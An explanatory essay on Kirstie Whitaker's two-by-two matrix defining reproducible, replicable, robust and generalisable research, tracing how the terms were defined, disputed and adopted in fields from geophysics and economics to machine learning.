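# Kirstie Whitaker's definitions of reproducible, replicable, robust and generalisable research

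## The confusion of terms and Whitaker's matrix, 1992–2018

Kirstie Whitaker defines reproducible, replicable, robust and generalisable research with a two-by-two matrix, based on whether the data and the analysis are the same as in the original study or different. Each term corresponds to a way of checking a published result, and the four checks catch different kinds of error. Rerunning the original analysis on the same data tests whether the result is reproducible, and repeating the study with new participants tests whether it is replicable. Applying a different analysis to the original data tests whether the result is robust, and changing both the data and the analysis tests whether it is generalisable.

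Whitaker is a neuroscientist who uses magnetic resonance imaging to study how the brain develops in childhood and adolescence. She finished her doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2012, worked in Cambridge's psychiatry department until 2017 and was a Mozilla Fellow for Science in 2016/17, according to the biographical note to Whitaker (2017), *Showing your working*. She then joined the Alan Turing Institute in London, Britain's national centre for data and artificial intelligence, where she led *The Turing Way*, an openly written handbook on reproducible, ethical and collaborative data science. Since January 2025 she has been executive director of the Berkeley Institute for Data Science, according to the UC OSPO Network's profile *Kirstie Whitaker*.

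### Two words with opposite meanings

In *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018), Lorena Barba of George Washington University traces the phrase "reproducible research" to a 1992 conference paper by the geophysicist Jon Claerbout and Martin Karrenbach. Claerbout's group at Stanford turned seismic recordings into images of the ground below, and those images depended on the software as much as on the recordings. By 1990, Claerbout required doctoral students to leave their theses in a state that let a colleague regenerate the calculations and figures with a single command. The group did this with make, a tool that runs a listed sequence of commands, and a standard filing system for data, programs and parameters. Claerbout and Karrenbach imagined a button on every figure caption that would recalculate the figure "from all its data, parameters, and programs". In this usage, "reproducible"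 meant that running the authors' code again on their data gave the same result.

Claerbout's laboratory needed only one word because it rarely had to gather new data. It worked mainly on recordings that the US Geological Survey had collected and published, as the linguist Mark Liberman pointed out in *Replicability vs. reproducibility* (Language Log, 2015). Epidemiologists did have reason to gather new data, and in 2006 Roger Peng and colleagues kept "reproducible" for rerunning an analysis and used "replication" for confirmation by independent investigators with their own data, methods, laboratories and instruments. They cared about reproducibility, the lesser standard, because many epidemiological studies cost too much to repeat or depend on an event, such as an outbreak, that cannot be repeated. In those cases, shared data and software are the most that a reader can demand. *Reproducible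 Research* (2020), a retrospective on the movement, keeps the same division and treats the two checks as serving quite different goals.

In a 2009 workshop paper for machine-learning researchers, Chris Drummond swapped the meanings of the two terms, using "replicability" for doing the same thing again without changes and "reproducibility" for getting the result again after changes. He also argued that an unchanged rerun is not worth doing. The best reply I know of, from the same year, does not depend on how the terms are defined.

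David Donoho and colleagues observed that if two people write their own programs and get different answers, they can find the cause only by comparing code and data in detail, which they can do only if both worked reproducibly. Liberman also rejected Drummond's argument, but he objected most to the swap of terms, since the older senses had been in print for years. He conceded to a commenter that Drummond's choice matches intuition, because a replica sounds more exact than a reproduction.

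The reversed usage gained official backing in June 2016. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, approved a system of badges for papers whose results had stood up to checking, and it defined its terms by who does the work and with what setup:

- Repeatability: the same team obtains the measurement again with the same setup.
- Replicability: a different team obtains it with the same setup, which in computing means with the author's own artifacts (the code, data and other files behind a paper).
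- Reproducibility: a different team obtains it with a different setup, using artifacts that it developed completely independently.

Rous (2017), in slides for a publishers' conference, described the matching badges. "Results Replicated" was for papers whose results others had obtained using, in part, the author's artifacts, and "Results Reproduced" was for those whose results others had obtained without them. Readers used to Claerbout's terminology would have expected the opposite.

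ACM cited the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, a standard reference on physical measurement. Barba found no definition of replicability in it. It defines reproducibility as agreement between measurements of the same or similar objects when the operator, instrument or place changes. Barba points out that this applies equally to a rerun, in which another researcher examines the same object on another computer. The reference therefore gave ACM little reason to prefer its own assignment of the terms.

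In 2020, after discussions with the National Information Standards Organization, ACM's Publications Board swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated". ACM announced the change in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a notice last revised on 24 August. *Available Badges*, sysartifacts' guide to the badges for systems research, dates the board's decision to July. Older papers kept their badges, with a version number to distinguish them from the new ones. "Results Reproduced" on a paper from 2018 therefore means that outsiders built their own artifacts, while on a paper from 2021 it means that they used the authors' artifacts.

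Barba's review, written before that reversal, sorts the literature into three usages and assigns fields to each.

| Usage | Fields |
| --- | --- |
| No distinction between the two words | Political science, economics |
| "Reproduce" for the same data and methods, "replicate" for a new study | Signal processing, scientific computing, econometrics, epidemiology, clinical studies, internal medicine, neurophysiology, computational biology, biomedical research, statistics |
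| The same distinction with the words exchanged | Microbiology, immunology, computer science |

Barba chose works she had already read and added others from a "random walk" through Google Scholar, so her list is better evidence of which conventions existed than of how common each was. Usage also varied within fields. Sharon Crook and two co-authors, writing about computational neuroscience in 2013, took their terms from Drummond, while Barba lists neurophysiology under the older usage. A brain researcher in 2016 could therefore encounter both conventions within neuroscience.

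### Four cells in place of two words

The earliest version of the matrix found so far dates from November 2016, five months after ACM approved its badges. It appears in the slides for *Showing your working*, a talk on neuroimaging that Whitaker gave in Cambridge. The subject is introduced under the title "Reproducible vs Replicable", which names only the two disputed terms. An empty grid follows, with "Data" across the top and "Code" down the side. Whitaker then fills in one cell per slide, starting with "Reproducible" at the top left, then "Replicable" to its right, "Robust" in the row below, and "Generalisable" last. The slides contain no written definitions, so each term's meaning comes from its position in the grid.

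With the row label that she later adopted, the matrix looks like this:

| | Same data | Different data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same analysis | Reproducible: the same analysis of the same data gives the same answer. | Replicable: the same analysis of different data gives a similar answer. |
| Different analysis | Robust: a different analysis of the same data, asking the same question, gives a similar answer. | Generalisable: a different analysis of different data gives a similar answer. |

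Whitaker's own research can illustrate the four terms. According to the Whitaker Lab site, her work has shown that myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres, increases in the brain's grey matter through adolescence. A laboratory might report such a rise from its own scans. If a colleague runs the laboratory's scripts on those scans and gets the same figure, the result is reproducible. If the scripts also find a rise in scans of other teenagers, it is replicable. If a different statistical model finds the rise in the original scans, it is robust. If a colleague still finds the rise using both new teenagers and a new model, it is generalisable.

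The matrix follows Claerbout and Peng on the two disputed terms, using "reproducible" where data and analysis both stay the same. It also divides what Peng called "replication". Peng and colleagues spoke of independent data and independent analytical methods together, which in the matrix is the bottom right cell. The statistics blog *Simply Statistics*, which Liberman quotes as part of the same tradition, required in 2012 that a replication collect new data and then perform the same analysis, which is the top right cell. Two writers who agreed about Drummond could therefore still mean different things by "replicable". The difference matters when a check fails, because if data and method have both changed, a contrary result does not show which was responsible. Changing one at a time narrows the search.

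Whitaker's matrix also does not record whether a different team did the work, which ACM's definitions depend on. A researcher who reruns her own script a year later belongs in the same cell as a stranger who downloads and runs it. ACM reversed its terms in 2020, but they still did not match the matrix. Under the new definitions, a group that writes its own software can earn "Results Replicated", and they do not make new data the deciding test, whereas Whitaker's definitions do.

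All four words were in use before Whitaker adopted them. Steven Goodman, Daniele Fanelli and John Ioannidis included them in 2016, along with "reliability", in a list of basic terms that lacked standard meanings. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had used three of them in a title in 1991. The idea of varying data and method separately also predated Whitaker. In 2007 the economist Daniel Hamermesh distinguished between "pure" replication (same data, same model), "statistical" replication (different but comparable data, same model) and "scientific" replication (a different sample and population, and perhaps a different model). Liberman's 2015 list of worthwhile checks covers three of Whitaker's four cells in plain prose. Barba's review describes no earlier grid with the same four labels, but it does not cite Whitaker's slides, so it could have omitted an earlier grid too. By June 2018 the four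 terms had also appeared together in microbiology, in the title of Schloss (2018), *Identifying and Overcoming Threats to Reproducibility, Replicability, Robustness, and Generalizability*.

### From "Code" to "Analysis"

In the slides for Whitaker's *The Turing Way* at the data conference csv,conf in May 2019, the grid has the same four words in the same places, but its rows are labelled "Analysis" instead of "Code". The slide with the grid links to the handbook's page of definitions. Whitaker (2020) used "Analysis" again in October 2020. She gives no reason for the change in either set of slides.

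Whitaker could have changed the "Code" label on her grid at any time between November 2016 and May 2019, and her talks in that interval do little to narrow the date. In September 2017 she and her Turing Institute colleague Martin O'Reilly opened a training session, *Reproducible research at the Turing*, by defining "reproducible research" and "open science". A year later, the abstract for Whitaker (2018), *Barriers to reproducible research (and how to overcome them)*, defined reproducible research as analyses that an independent scientist can recreate in full. The word "analyses" resembles the later label, but it was already in the subtitle of her 2016 talk, when the grid still said "Code", so its use in 2018 doesn't show that the label had changed.

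The new label moves some cases from one cell to another. Suppose a researcher rewrites a laboratory's MATLAB script in Python, keeps every statistical step, and runs it on the original scans. A matching answer would be robust under the 2016 label because the code is different, but arguably just reproducible under the 2019 label because the method is the same. If the researcher instead leaves the program untouched and changes one setting in a parameter file, such as how heavily to smooth the images, a matching answer would be reproducible under the 2016 label and robust under the 2019 label, because the analysis has changed but the code has not.

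Liberman had already separated the two things that "Code" combines. He wrote that rewriting a method and applying it to the original data tests a new program or exposes coding errors, while applying a different model to those data tests the hypothesis itself. If the rewritten program gives the same result, the original program did what its authors described. If a different model does, the finding does not depend on their choice of method, which is more interesting to learn and is what "robust" suggests. "Analysis" fits that meaning better, but its boundary is vaguer, because a computer can check whether two files are identical, while only a person who knows the field can judge whether two programs carry out the same method.

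Others had their own names for rewriting the code. Crook and her co-authors used "cross-replicability" for running the same model with different software, and acknowledged that the line between this and reproducibility was not always clear. The journal *ReScience*, which publishes new implementations of published computational work, used "replicating" in 2017. Even people who adopted Whitaker's grid had not settled what counts as a different analysis. A report on the reproducibility programme of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, adapts her figure and counts reimplemented code as a different analysis, and perhaps a different computer architecture too (hosted as course material by the University of Edinburgh, 2025).

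Identical code can produce different output on different computers. In her 2019 talk, Whitaker described the case of Elena Kochkina, who had built a neural network that sorts replies to a rumour on Twitter into those that support, deny, query or comment on it. Kochkina had access only to her university's computing cluster for such work. "How would I have known that it would be different on a different machine?!" she asked. The data and code were the same, but neither "Code" nor "Analysis" as a row label specifies whether the machine must be too.

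## The Turing Way's written definitions and the objections to them, from 2019

Whitaker's slides had four words in a grid, and she explained them aloud. A handbook needs written definitions, but *The Turing Way* had only one at first. An early build of its page *Definitions of reproducibility* shows the grid, labelled "Kirstie's definition of reproducible research". Below the older terminologies, contributors defined reproducible research as having both data and code available for a full rerun. Readers had to work out "replicable", "robust" and "generalisable" from the grid.

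The current page of The Turing Way defines all four terms in words and no longer includes Whitaker's name. It also has an illustration by Scriberia, whose artist had drawn at the project's writing events in Manchester and London, according to a Turing Way newsletter.

The date of the change is uncertain. The front page of The Turing Way's early build links to an archived copy from 30 October 2019, so the build is no older than that. In January 2020, Whitaker's slides for a brain-imaging meeting (Whitaker, 2020) still linked the matrix to the page's old address, while Whitaker's October slides link to a new one. In between, contributors reorganised the handbook into five guides and released it as version 1.0.0, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of the-turing-way*. That log has no mention of the definitions. López-Ibáñez, Branke and Paquete (2021) summarised all four in *Reproducibility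 in Evolutionary Computation*. My best guess is that contributors added the written definitions as part of the 2020 reorganisation.

*The role of metadata in reproducible computational research* (2020) credits the terms to Whitaker by name, while later works credit "The Turing Way Community". Whitaker seems to have wanted this, since she told NCCPE, a British centre for public engagement, that the handbook "doesn't belong to me, and it isn't written by me".

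### What the four definitions require

The written definitions follow the cells of the matrix, except that "generalisable" describes a result formed by combining replicable and robust findings. Schoch, Wagner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Computational Reproducibility in Computational Social Science* that the definitions also add a standard of success, which the grid lacks. The standard is strictest for "reproducible" work, which must give the same answer every time. "Replicable" work must give a qualitatively similar answer, and "robust" work a qualitatively similar or identical one. If the data and the analysis are both unchanged, a different answer means that something has gone wrong or that someone failed to record a relevant detail. But a new group of teenagers will never show exactly the same rise in myelin as the first group, so a replicable result can only be expected to be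 similar.

Neither "the same" nor "qualitatively similar" is a precise standard. According to *Reproducibility definition*, a guide hosted by the university in Grenoble, "the same" can mean anything from identical bits to overlapping confidence intervals. The handbook's page has no test for "qualitatively similar". Users have set different standards. *The TELOS Collaboration Approach to Reproducibility and Open Science* (2025), from a group of theoretical physicists, adopts three of the handbook's terms but requires "the same results" for "replicable" and only results that lead to the same conclusions for "robust".

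The handbook's example of a robust result, two pipelines in R and Python that give the same answer, is also odd. A faithful translation changes only the code, so the example fits the grid's 2016 row label, "Code", better than the later label, "Analysis".

A larger change was to what "reproducible" describes. In the early build, it described what the researchers had made available, and in the current definition it describes what happens when someone reruns the analysis. A laboratory that publishes its scans and scripts meets the early definition even if the scripts give a different figure on the next run. Under the current one, a hospital can keep its scans private and still qualify if it gets the same figure every time. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) credits Goodman and colleagues with a similar distinction between work described well enough to repeat and work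 whose results hold up on repetition. The handbook still contains both versions, because the introduction to its reproducibility guide keeps the older one.

### Reinhart and Rogoff's debt figures

Whitaker used a case from economics in talks in July 2019 (Whitaker, 2019) and October 2020, under the heading "Academic errors have real world effects". In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economic growth falls sharply once a country's public debt exceeds 90% of its GDP. Politicians used the finding to argue for austerity. It was the only evidence on how high debt affects growth in Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which the US House of Representatives passed.

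The calculation was simple. Reinhart and Rogoff took 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009 and sorted each country's years into four bands by level of debt. Within each band, they averaged each country's growth and then averaged the countries. Above 90% debt, the published figure was −0.1% a year. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, put it at 2.2%. They found three main problems:

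- **A spreadsheet error.** The formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which dropped Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.
- **Excluded years.** Reinhart and Rogoff left out the late 1940s for Australia, Canada and New Zealand without explaining why. New Zealand's economy grew by between 7.7% and 11.9% in three of its four missing years. Only 1951, when it shrank by 7.6%, remained in the top band.
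- **Weighting by country.** Each country counted once, however long it spent in the band. New Zealand's single year therefore counted as much as Britain's 19 years, in which growth averaged 2.4%.

Herndon and colleagues recalculated the figure with each problem alone and in combination.

| Problems included in the calculation | Average growth above 90% debt |
| --- | --- |
| None | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet error | 1.9% |
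| Excluded years | 1.9% |
| Country weighting | 1.9% |
| Spreadsheet error and excluded years | 1.7% |
| Spreadsheet error and country weighting | 1.4% |
| Excluded years and country weighting | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three, plus a copying error for New Zealand | −0.1% |

No single problem lowers the figure by more than 0.3 points. Most of the drop comes from the excluded years and the weighting together, because the exclusions leave New Zealand with one terrible year and the weighting counts that year as much as all of another country's years.

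The published figure was reproducible in the handbook's sense, although outsiders could not establish this for three years. Herndon and colleagues first tried to reproduce it from the data on Reinhart and Rogoff's website, but failed because the files did not specify which series, years and methods the paper had used. In April 2013 Reinhart and Rogoff sent their working spreadsheet, which gave the same −0.1% but also repeated every mistake behind it. López-Ibáñez and colleagues warn of the same risk with shared code, and cite a bug that spread from one implementation of an algorithm into many software packages and may have affected hundreds of papers. Still, Herndon and colleagues found the mistakes only because they had the spreadsheet.

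It is unclear whether correcting an error counts as a "different analysis". If "analysis" means the steps Reinhart and Rogoff carried out, then averaging all 20 countries is a different analysis, and their result was reproducible but not robust. If it means the method they intended, then averaging all 20 is the same analysis done properly, and their result was not reproducible. The first reading is more practical, since anyone can see what a spreadsheet does but a critic has to guess at intentions. However, it makes the mistake sound too respectable, because "not robust" suggests that two defensible methods disagree, and Reinhart and Rogoff have acknowledged the spreadsheet error.

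The weighting is a real choice of method, so it belongs under "robust". Herndon and colleagues concede that 19 consecutive British years may not deserve 19 times the weight of one year in New Zealand, because growth in one year is related to growth in the next. Their criticism does not depend on the weighting, since correcting everything else still gives a figure of 1.9%. The excluded years are harder to classify. They were in the working spreadsheet, so dropping them looks like a step in the analysis. But if "the data" means the observations that went into the average, adding back 14 observations changes the data, and the check belongs under "replicable".

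Whether 2.2% is "qualitatively similar" to −0.1% depends on the claim. In the corrected figures, average growth is still lower above 90% debt (2.2%) than in the band below (3.2%). A claim only that growth was slower would pass. But Reinhart and Rogoff claimed that average growth was several percentage points lower, and the corrected gap is one point. Anyone applying the handbook's definitions therefore has to decide first exactly which claim they are checking.

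### Who reruns the analysis, and on what

Schoch and colleagues object that the handbook's definition of "reproducible" does not specify who should be able to rerun the analysis or in what computational environment (the hardware, operating system and software versions). They give the example of quanteda, a popular package for analysing text. Its developers rewrote much of it, and many code snippets in the paper that introduced it now run only on releases from before April 2021. A researcher with the same data and code can therefore get an error.

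They argue that nobody can make code give the same answer in every environment. Researchers can instead share instructions for rebuilding the original environment, covering the operating system, its components, and the versions of the programming language and all software libraries. Tools such as Docker can rebuild an environment automatically from such instructions.

The handbook's contributors knew about the problem and added a chapter on reproducible environments early in the project. But people quote the definition without the chapter, and the definition alone doesn't address Elena Kochkina's question about why her neural network behaved differently on another machine. I think the objection is right on this point. Adding "in the same computational environment" to the definition would mostly resolve it, as long as researchers also recorded that environment.

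It is less clear who does the rerun. According to the current page, others should be able to recreate the work "independently", but the definition of a reproducible result leaves this out. *The TELOS Collaboration Approach to Reproducibility and Open Science* includes "another researcher" in each of its definitions, a condition that the matrix lacks.

Schoch and colleagues keep the handbook's sentence and add that the original investigators and other researchers can check the result with openly shared materials. They then distinguish three levels:

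1. The authors have shared everything, including details of the environment, but no outsider has confirmed the result.
2. A trusted third party, such as a journal or a secure data centre, has confirmed it using materials with restricted access.
3. External researchers have confirmed it using openly shared materials.

The levels are meant to expose "open-washing", in which researchers make work look reproducible for marketing. They record how far anyone has checked a result, which is separate from whether the data and the analysis were the same, so a paper could report both.

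### Reproducible but not open

The second level allows for sensitive data, as *The Turing Way* has since the early build. The current page has a section called "Reproducible But Not Open", in which contributors promise guidance for researchers who cannot share everything. In January 2020, Whitaker followed the matrix with a slide that read "FAIR….but not always open". FAIR is a set of standards for looking after data so that it is findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable.

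Under the current definition, a result from a hospital's private scans is reproducible if an authorised colleague reruns the analysis on them and gets the same answer. The older definition requires data and code to be available, so it fits this case less well unless "available" can mean available to a few approved people.

López-Ibáñez and colleagues are stricter, arguing that showing code or data only to reviewers, under a nondisclosure agreement, does not improve reproducibility because other researchers never get access. They recommend basing the main conclusion on unrestricted material, such as synthetic data, and reporting the sensitive results as a supplement. This suits their field, where researchers can often invent a test problem. It would not work in Whitaker's field, where a trusted third party is the better option because researchers cannot use synthetic scans to show that myelin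 increases in real teenagers.

### Random seeds and test problems

López-Ibáñez and colleagues work on evolutionary computation, in which algorithms search for good solutions by repeatedly varying and selecting candidates. These algorithms make random choices generated from a starting number called a seed. With a new seed, the same code can give a different answer on the same problem. Fixing the seed satisfies the handbook's definition of "reproducible", but the result could be a fluke of that seed.

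They therefore separate random factors from fixed ones. A random factor, such as the seed, is one that the experimenter samples from a range of possible values, and the paper's claim is supposed to hold across that range. A fixed factor, such as a hand-picked test problem or a parameter setting, has specific values that the experimenter chose, and the evidence directly supports claims about those values only. Together with the artifacts, this gives four kinds of study:

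| Study | Artifacts | Random factors | Fixed factors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeatability | Original | Original | Original |
| Reproducibility | Original | New | Original |
| Replicability | New | New | Original |
| Generalisability | Original or new | New | New |

The matrix doesn't make this distinction, because it has a single column for "different" data. Suppose a laboratory scans teenagers from one city. Another random sample from that city tests whether the first sample was unusual, while a sample from another country tests whether the finding extends to a population the laboratory never studied. The finding counts as "replicable" if either sample gives a similar answer, although the second result supports a much bigger claim. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), the NeurIPS report that adapted Whitaker's grid, notes the ambiguity and assumes that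 the new data come from a similar distribution.

They also recommend an order for investigating failures. If a result does not hold on new test problems or parameter settings, the researcher should go back to the original ones. If it still fails, the researcher should use the original artifacts and, if possible, the original seeds. The point at which the result reappears shows what it depended on. The unchanged rerun, which Drummond thought worthless, is therefore useful. A researcher can work through Whitaker's matrix in the same way, from the bottom right cell back to the top left.

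### What "generalisable" can claim

The fourth definition, "generalisable", is the most disputed. Its position in the grid implies that the answer holds when both data and analysis differ. But after linking the term to replicable and robust findings, contributors warn on the same handbook page that running different software on a different dataset "does not provide generalised results". They add that it takes many more steps to learn how well the work applies to all aspects of the research question.

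Other writers have chosen between these readings. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* follows the grid and requires the same conclusions with different data and tools. López-Ibáñez and colleagues summarise the handbook's generalisability as replicability combined with robustness, although in their own scheme a study can test generalisability with the original code.

The two readings are not equivalent, because a result can survive each change separately and fail when both are made together. In the debt example, leaving out the disputed years lowers the corrected figure from 2.2% to 1.9%, and so does switching to country weighting. Someone who treats the first as a change of data and the second as a change of analysis might call the finding both replicable and robust, even though making both changes lowers the figure to 0.3%.

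Even a result that passes all the checks may be narrow. In *Generalizability*, an entry in the glossary of the open-science training group FORRT, O’Mahony, Fillon and colleagues give the word two meanings. The first is how far findings apply to broader groups of people, settings or situations. The second, which they credit to *The Turing Way* and Scriberia, is a test of the same hypothesis on new data with modified materials or analysis. A laboratory could satisfy the second meaning by scanning new teenagers from the same city and using a new statistical model, yet learn nothing about teenagers elsewhere.

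The handbook's contributors do not insist on their vocabulary. The introduction to the reproducibility guide calls it "absolutely fine for us each to use different words" and offers the definitions to prevent misunderstandings while reading the handbook. That line is absent from an older version, The Turing Way's *Reproducibility*, but was there by 2 February 2021, when LaLIST's *guide for reproducible research* (2021) quoted it. Accepting different vocabularies is reasonable, but it relies on describing other people's definitions accurately, and the current page still gives ACM's definitions from before ACM reversed them in 2020.

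Being tolerant about terminology also does not help readers who encounter "generalisable" without the warning. The Carpentries Incubator's teaching material *Reproducible Research Discussion* reuses the handbook's definitions and Scriberia's drawing. It describes generalisable results as "broadly applicable to different types of data or contexts", and gives the example that everything we drop falls, so gravity exists.

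## Use in machine learning, 2019–2026

On 23 July 2019 Whitaker gave a talk, *Reproducible science and the UK Reproducibility Network* (Whitaker, 2019), at a workshop on reproducible machine learning at the Alan Turing Institute. Machine learning researchers train a model, a program that learns patterns from examples, and then measure how well it handles examples it has not seen. The line between data and analysis is hard to draw in this field because the trained model is a product of both the data and the code.

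### The NeurIPS programme

In the same year, the NeurIPS conference started a reproducibility programme. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, a report on the programme by Joelle Pineau and colleagues, takes its figure from Whitaker's online repository. They suggest that a different computer architecture, like new code, may make the analysis different, but they assume that moving an experiment to another computer changes too little to matter. Without that assumption, few outsiders could test whether a result is reproducible, because most don't have the original machine.

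The programme concentrated on the "reproducible" cell. Pineau and colleagues do not argue for leaving out the other three, but a conference can ask authors for code far more easily than it can gather new data for over a thousand accepted papers. They do respond to the objection that sharing code spreads any mistakes in it. They agree that writing new code from the paper's description, which belongs under "robust", guards against this, but they say that having the original code makes a result much easier to verify.

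The first of the programme's three parts was a policy of expecting, but not requiring, researchers to share their code for accepted papers with new algorithms. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. ICML, another large machine-learning conference, reached 67% in 2019 by encouraging code sharing, so some of the rise probably reflects a wider trend.

The second part was a challenge in which volunteers, often students on a course, tried to reproduce accepted papers. They claimed 173 papers, up from 90 in the previous challenge, and 84 reports went through review. Pineau and colleagues give no overall success rate because most reports were too detailed to reduce to a score. Many reports linked to code the volunteers had written themselves, so by the programme's definitions the challenge also tested whether results were robust.

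The third part was a compulsory checklist about how authors had run and reported their experiments. Thirty-four percent of reviewers said the answers helped them evaluate a paper. For 36% of submissions, authors considered error bars inapplicable to their results. Without a measure of spread, a reader cannot tell whether a slightly different score on a rerun is a failure to reproduce the result or ordinary variation.

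Pineau and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that any of this improved the papers. Submissions with code got higher scores from reviewers, but that may be because careful authors are more likely to share code.

Later evidence on checklists is a little more favourable. In *Replication, Reproducibility, and Generalisation*, a lecture at the University of Edinburgh, Allaway (2025) used the NeurIPS figure to teach the matrix, then presented a 2023 study in which Magnusson and colleagues examined a similar checklist at language-processing conferences. About 77% of reviewers at two of the conferences found the checklist somewhat or very useful. However, the checklists for 848 submissions, 8.2% of the total, had the same answer to every question, which suggests that some authors did not take them seriously.

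NeurIPS still relies mostly on disclosure. Its *Main Track Handbook* (2026) requires authors to complete a checklist but only "strongly" encourages them to share code and data, and it tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper. The challenge became an official conference track in 2026, on an experimental basis. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* invites work on reproducibility, replicability and generalisability, including failed attempts. It does not define the three terms or mention robustness, although new implementations of published methods would presumably qualify.

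### Raff's 255 papers

Pineau and colleagues cite Raff's *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019). Raff tried to implement the methods of 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He wrote new code for each one, using standard libraries, and excluded any paper whose original code he had seen before succeeding. He confirmed 63.5% of the results.

Raff counted an attempt as successful if the new code confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims. For claims about speed, the right order of magnitude was enough, so a 300-fold gain could confirm a claimed 700-fold gain. For comparisons between algorithms, at least 90% of the proposed algorithm's rankings had to match. As a last resort, Raff accepted numbers within 10% of those reported. By these standards, 162 papers passed.

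On the NeurIPS reading of the matrix, Raff's study tests whether results are robust, at least where Raff used the original datasets. The later row label, "Analysis", makes this classification less clear, because Raff was trying to carry out the same method with different code. Either way, Raff never ran the papers' original code, so 63.5% is not the share of papers whose code gives the published answer when rerun.

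The figure is also not an estimate of how many machine-learning findings are true, because Raff chose papers by interest and an attempt could fail when the description left out a detail. The strongest predictor of success was readability, measured by how many times he had to read a paper before he could implement it. Whether the authors had released code made no significant difference, which is unsurprising because Raff did not use their code.

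Five years later, in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) classified the study under "replicability", a term they use when a different team uses different code, different data or both. They also sorted 101 papers on scientific rigour by main topic. Only 4% dealt mainly with running the original code on new data, which they call "adaptability" and Whitaker calls "replicable". They consider this neglect one of the field's most glaring shortfalls.

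### What counts as the same when a model is trained

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 labelled texts, trains a model on 900 of them and tests it on the other 100. A second laboratory uses the same texts and code but holds back a different 100 for testing, so its training and test sets differ from the first laboratory's.

The way a dataset is split for training and testing can noticeably change a model's score. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, report that RoBERTa, a widely used model for classifying text, can have an F1 score of 0.81 on one split of a dataset and 0.9 on another. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. They recommend dividing the data into ten parts, testing on each part in turn, repeating the whole procedure ten times with new divisions, and reporting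 the average and spread of the 100 scores. Fixing one split would make the score reproducible, but any luck in that split would still affect it. A new split adds no new texts, so under Whitaker's definitions it seems better to call it "same data" and reserve "replicable" for tests on texts that the first laboratory never had.

Random seeds cause a similar problem. A seed typically determines a model's starting values and the order in which it sees the examples. Raff and colleagues cite 2018 work on reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error. In that work, changing the seed significantly altered how much a method seemed to improve on its rivals. A new seed is neither new data nor a different method, so it fits the matrix best if the "answer" is an average over many seeds, which should barely change with new ones.

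Changing a hyperparameter, a setting that researchers choose before training, makes a different analysis. One example is the learning rate, which controls how strongly the model adjusts after each batch of examples. The classification is less clear when researchers find these settings by automated search, as they often do, because a second team running the same search may end up with different values. Pineau and colleagues also point to studies in which new methods were often no better than old ones after a more thorough search of the settings. A claimed improvement that disappears in this way may be reproducible, but it is not robust.

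Hardware matters because different chips and software can round numbers at different points. The NeurIPS assumption that such differences are negligible is reasonable for a claim that one method beats another by a wide margin. It is not safe for a claim about an exact score, or for a case such as Elena Kochkina's neural network, which behaved differently on another machine.

### Gundersen's alternative

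*The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) treats implementation, supporting software and hardware as separate factors, and drops the distinction between reproducibility and replication. Gundersen calls a result reproducible if independent investigators who follow the original team's documentation reach the same conclusion.

He then classifies attempts in two ways. The first is by the documentation the investigators use: a written description alone (R1), the description with code (R2), with data (R3), or with both (R4). If new code counts as a different analysis, these types correspond to Whitaker's cells. The table assumes that an outside team does the work.

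| Code | Data | Whitaker | Gundersen | Raff and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Original | Reproducible | R4 | Reproducibility |
| Original | New | Replicable | R2 | Adaptability |
| New | Original | Robust | R3 | Replicability |
| New | New | Generalisable | R1 | Replicability |

Gundersen's second classification, which has no counterpart in the matrix, sorts experiments by how closely the new result agrees with the old one. For example, an experiment might compare programs for reading handwritten digits. It is "outcome reproducible" if a rerun gives every image the same label as before. It is "analysis reproducible" if some labels change but the same analysis, a comparison of error rates, leads to the same interpretation. It is "interpretation reproducible" if the investigators use another measure and still conclude that the same program is best. These categories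 are more precise than asking for a "qualitatively similar" answer.

Harald Semmelrock and colleagues adopt Gundersen's scheme in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* and emphasise a trade-off he describes. Sharing more makes it easier to get the same result again, but a result that still holds with new code and new data supports a more general conclusion.

Gundersen's scheme is better for reporting exactly what happened in a check, while the matrix is easier to remember and makes it clearer what someone should change next. A researcher could use both by naming the cell and then adding Gundersen's degree of agreement. Other schemes are more detailed. *PRIMAD-LID* (2026) builds on the eleven factors, from the investigators to the interpretation, that Gundersen used to compare earlier definitions. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues, 2023)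 extends the NeurIPS version of Whitaker's diagram by adding a box for reruns by the original team and another for corroboration, meaning new evidence for the underlying hypothesis.

### Treating scores as measurements

A more basic criticism came from researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. In *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021) print Whitaker's table, with "Code" as the row label, among six sets of definitions. They find the six sets incompatible and incomplete, partly because some never explain what "same" means, a criticism that applies to Whitaker's table. They also note that some definitions do not cover a team reproducing its own work, but Whitaker's do, because they apply regardless of who does the work.

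They prefer the *International Vocabulary of Metrology*, the reference on measurement that ACM had cited. It defines reproducibility as a property of a measurement, such as a model's accuracy score, rather than of a finding. Researchers list the conditions they kept or changed, measure again, and report how widely the values spread, so they don't have to decide whether 0.87 is "similar" to 0.91. The spread is called repeatability when the conditions stay the same and reproducibility when they change.

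That decision causes trouble in practice. Four teams tried to reproduce one essay-grading system and all found similarly large deviations from the original scores, but only one concluded that its attempt had failed.

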